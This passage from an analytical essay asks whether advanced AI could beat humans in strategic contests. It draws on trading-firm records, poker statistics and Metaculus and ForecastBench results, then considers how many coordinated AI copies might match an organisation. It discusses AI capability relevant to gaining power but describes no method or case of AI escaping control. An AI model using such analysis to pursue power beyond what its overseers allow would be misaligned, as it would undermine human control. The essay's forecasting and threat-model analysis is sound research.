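| Time until results | Seconds to years | Months to years | Years | Days for a battle, years for a war |
| Repetitions | Up to millions | Many sales, few big decisions | A few elections in a career | Very few |
| What the loser can lose | Usually the money staked | The company | Office, sometimes rights | Lives, territory or the state |

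Strategic contests outside markets have no price that pools many people's judgments, which suggests they leave more room for skill. Traders who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, which pushes the price down. Nobody can bet against a general's plan in this way, so a bad strategy can last as long as a few powerful people believe in it.

*Playing in the dark*, an essay on how to judge progress in AI safety, discusses the "Whiz Kids", young analysts who worked for the American defence secretary Robert McNamara. They tracked casualty figures and bombing missions in Vietnam, and their numbers improved while the United States lost the war. The essay treats this as a warning against expecting much from brilliant technical people. It is also an example of a huge error that lasted for years, the kind a better strategist would hope to find.

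Forecasting sites and betting markets pool opinions about some public events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the pooled forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some very important areas. Because the bias is consistent, a better forecaster can predict the error.

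A leader keeps an advantage for longer when rivals are slow to copy it. Published trading patterns lost more than half their profit within a few years, but some industrial leads have lasted decades. Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Making them depends on countless small tricks spread among employees, which nobody could write down in full. The difficulty of copying this know-how rewards whoever gets ahead, but it also protects Zeiss from a cleverer newcomer with no experience of making mirrors. AI may weaken this protection if companies record how their staff work and let it analyse the recordings.

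People who learn the results of their decisions years later, if at all, probably make many mistakes that they never correct, which leaves room for improvement. But slow feedback also makes it hard for an AI to learn. Barak and Edelman note that if every step of a plan might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a useful result falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk at each step, 60% of ten-step plans avoid a dead end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step plans do. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in a war.

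Medallion is a poor guide to single contests because its small edge depends on many repetitions. Being right 50.75% of the time can make billions of dollars over millions of trades, but it would hardly help a side that fights one war. In poker, according to *Playing in the dark*, a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs that edge over fewer than about 100,000 hands. The essay contrasts this with history, which happens only once.

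Still, a war or a company's rise involves many decisions. Suppose a contest consists of 101 independent and equally important decisions, and whoever gets more of them right wins. A side with a 50.75% chance on each would win about 56% of such contests, and a side with a 55% chance about 84%. Real decisions differ greatly in importance, and the choice to start a war can matter more than all the later ones combined.

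Medallion's edge may also be so small because rival traders have already removed the larger pricing errors. In contests where nobody can profit by correcting mistakes, a more capable player might be right much more often than 55% of the time. We can't tell how often from the market record, because competition among traders has removed the evidence.

The stakes of a contest affect how much an edge matters, not whether one exists. A trader with good forecasts can profitably invest only a limited amount, and the losers can trade again the next day with whatever money they have left. The winner of a war or a coup can take everything and prevent a rematch, so even a modest advantage may be worth a great deal. The risk of losing everything also gives people a strong reason to avoid such contests or deter opponents from starting them.

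### AI forecasts of world events

Forecasting tournaments offer a more direct test, because their questions cover elections, wars and companies, and entrants need no capital or fast connections. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, combines each team's forecasts into one, and scores the teams against each other. A negative score means that the humans did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average scores:

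| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two results are statistical ties, but the best individual humans still had a small lead. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

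Bots have done better in some other contests. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026) reports that a system from the London startup Mantic beat all 676 human entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautions that results in such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

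*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. The prediction may soon be falsified, but the team results show AI catching up with trained humans, not meaningfully outperforming them. If people are close to the limit, bots should reach their level and then stop improving. The small change from spring to summer is consistent with that, but also with steady progress hidden by noise. A clear lead for the bots over the next few seasons would be strong evidence against the prediction.

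The best human and AI forecasters have reached a similar level, well short of perfection. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people unusually skilled at predicting world events. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who always said 50% would score 50, and one who was always certain and right would score 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the comparison is rough because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024. Nobody knows how much of the 31-point gap between the best forecasters and a perfect score is due to chance.

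Some of the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters could see the market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of prices as strong opponents therefore holds for world events as well as shares, and for today's AI systems as well as people. But the result doesn't show whether the price is close to the limit of possible accuracy or merely more accurate than anyone who has tried to beat it so far.

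On at least one subject, forecasters have not been near the limit. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard problems in mathematics. One miss could be bad luck, but relative efficiency rules out repeated errors in the same direction, because anyone who noticed the pattern could have made better forecasts.

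De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. He says a language model can do in half an hour work that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time for such research, so part of their error may come from lack of time rather than chance.

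A strategist also needs to forecast the effects of possible actions. Knowing how a particular policy would change an election result is more useful than knowing who will probably win. Alexander writes that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

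### One mind, many copies or an organisation

Medallion's record shows what Renaissance, a firm of some 300 people with decades of data, can do, rather than what one brilliant person can do. Grace argues that most human power likewise comes from combined resources rather than individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. On this view, we should not expect a single AI somewhat cleverer than any trader to match Renaissance.

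But an AI system need not work alone, because its owners can run as many copies as they have computers for. How much the copies add depends on what they do. If they all forecast the same event and average their answers, the variance of the error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*),

where σ² is the variance for one copy, *n* is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand copies reduce the variance by only a fifth. With a correlation of 0.2, they reduce it by almost four fifths. Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so they would lack much of the variety that makes market prices accurate.

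Adding different systems to a team helps only if they are good. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer tournament, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.3, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

Copies are more useful when they divide the work. A thousand of them could study a thousand companies, and Grinold's law implies that many small independent forecasts can produce a very steady profit. They could also share everything they learned, which Renaissance achieves only by paying its staff well enough to stay. Copies organised this way would be much more like Renaissance than like Simons, so the firm's success is better evidence of what many copies could do together than of what one machine could do alone.

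They would still lack things that Renaissance has besides skill, such as its own money and banks that trust it. Grace points out that an AI's power would depend partly on what people allowed it to own and do. The profits of today's trading systems go to the firms that run them.
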